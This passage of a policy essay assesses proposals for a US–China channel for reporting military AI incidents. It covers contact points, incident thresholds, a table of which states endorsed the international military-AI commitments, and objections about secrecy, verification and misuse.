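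Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic and prefers red lines that both sides can accept. Its researcher Sun Chenghao calls for named contact points, emergency procedures and an agreed classification of incidents. Lim and Kok report that he thinks such a mechanism requires only an acknowledgement that both countries are vulnerable, not strategic trust. The newsletter AI Safety in China describes similar advice from Chinese experts, including scenario exercises that the two countries could run jointly or in parallel.

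Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing dialogue modelled on the maritime safety talks that the US and Chinese armed forces began in 1998. They argue that such talks last when the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides see a benefit. But China cancelled the maritime talks in 2022 after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, also want Washington and Beijing to talk regularly. Their organisation, the Institute for Security and Technology, runs CATALINK, a project to build a communications system resilient enough to help prevent or contain a conflict. CATALINK is meant to address line failures, but in the US–China cases the usual problem was that nobody answered a working line.

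Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, treats the September deal as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes a rival's conduct more transparent. This is the most useful standard for judging the deal, which is not arms control because it does not restrain either country's AI and has no enforcement or verification. CNAS (2021) had already explored such measures for military AI, including standards for notifying other states about AI-enabled systems. CNAS (2026) called military AI the most tractable subject for US–China talks because both countries want to avoid unintended escalation. The rules CSIS wants on attacks against battle networks would be harder to negotiate.

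These proposals are more compatible than their different emphases suggest, but some could help sooner than others. Governments could name contact points and agree on a form of notice in weeks. The form matters because they have not said what counts as an incident. If each side reported every software error, a serious warning might be lost among trivial ones, but reporting only disasters would leave both sides without practice before the first real call. A reasonable threshold for military cases would be any error that had caused armed forces to move towards the other country's people, ships or aircraft. The misidentified freighter would meet this threshold, and the cargo ship would too if CNN's account is correct.

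Agreeing on red lines for nuclear command and a common definition of human control would take longer. The diplomats would also have to find the right counterparts. According to AsiaOne, China's Foreign Ministry handles AI in its arms-control department, while the United States divides the subject among several agencies.

### International commitments and who declined them

States have made several political commitments on military AI since 2023, none of them legally binding. The most important call for human responsibility, testing and compliance with the law of war.

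| Commitment | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| US-led Political Declaration on military AI and autonomy, 2023 | Endorsed | Has not endorsed |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | Endorsed | Declined |
| Declaration at A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | Declined | Declined |

Only 35 of the 85 countries at the meeting in A Coruña signed its declaration. Russia has not joined any of the four. The UN General Assembly easily passed a resolution on AI in nuclear command in December 2025, but most nuclear-armed states did not vote for it.

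At Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). China wants the United Nations to be the main forum, but in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), a Foreign Ministry spokesman describes talks with Washington as an important addition to it. The bilateral channel is thus one of the few arrangements on AI incidents that both governments currently accept, partly because it is non-binding. Lawfare observes that governments increasingly choose non-binding measures because treaties have become so hard to conclude, and that in the United States such measures need no approval from Congress.

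### Secrecy, verification and misuse

Military officers may object that the rival learns something from every notice. If the Americans admit that their software confused two ships, Chinese planners learn that the software can confuse ships like those. This is a real drawback, but silence has one too, because the Chinese crews saw the helicopter and will supply their own explanation. A fixed form limits what is revealed by covering only what the forces are doing now and leaving the cause for later. Kyle Chan of Brookings, cited by EconoTimes, suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive. However, the details a government most wants to withhold are often the ones that would make its explanation convincing.

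The difficulty of verification is a weaker objection for incidents than for general promises. A rival can see a ship turn round, but not whether a person or a program decided to turn it. Hotline messages should therefore concentrate on movements, and nobody should expect the channel to confirm claims about human control. States can also start with an agreement that has no verification and add it later. In the Helsinki agreement of 1975, European states, the United States, Canada and the Soviet Union promised to announce military manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops three weeks ahead, with no inspections. In Stockholm in 1986 they lowered the threshold to 13,000, doubled the notice to six weeks and allowed inspectors on the ground.

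A state could also misuse the channel, by calling an attack an accident or by promising an explanation while it moves its forces, though it could do the same through an ambassador or a press conference. A dedicated line adds a dated record of what each government said, so a government that lies loses some credibility on the next call. That loss is small if the lie is meant to cover the start of a war. The sensible response is to keep watching the other state's forces during the conversation and to take precautions that are easy to reverse.

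Chinese officers have long complained that safety arrangements near their coast mostly protect American surveillance missions and so encourage more of them. An AI channel could similarly encourage a government to field unreliable software if it expected to be able to apologise for failures. Requiring the sender to follow each notice with a report on what it had changed would make repeated apologies embarrassing, but it wouldn't stop a government willing to accept the embarrassment.

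Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the two countries could easily set up such a mechanism but may not use it effectively. A simple test would be for each government to send the other an unannounced message once a month and record how long a named official takes to acknowledge it. Harjani also points out that the arrangement leaves out private companies, which build most of the models and may be the first to know when one goes wrong. A government cannot report an incident it does not know about, so both countries would need a domestic rule that sets a deadline for companies to report incidents to the office that staffs the line.
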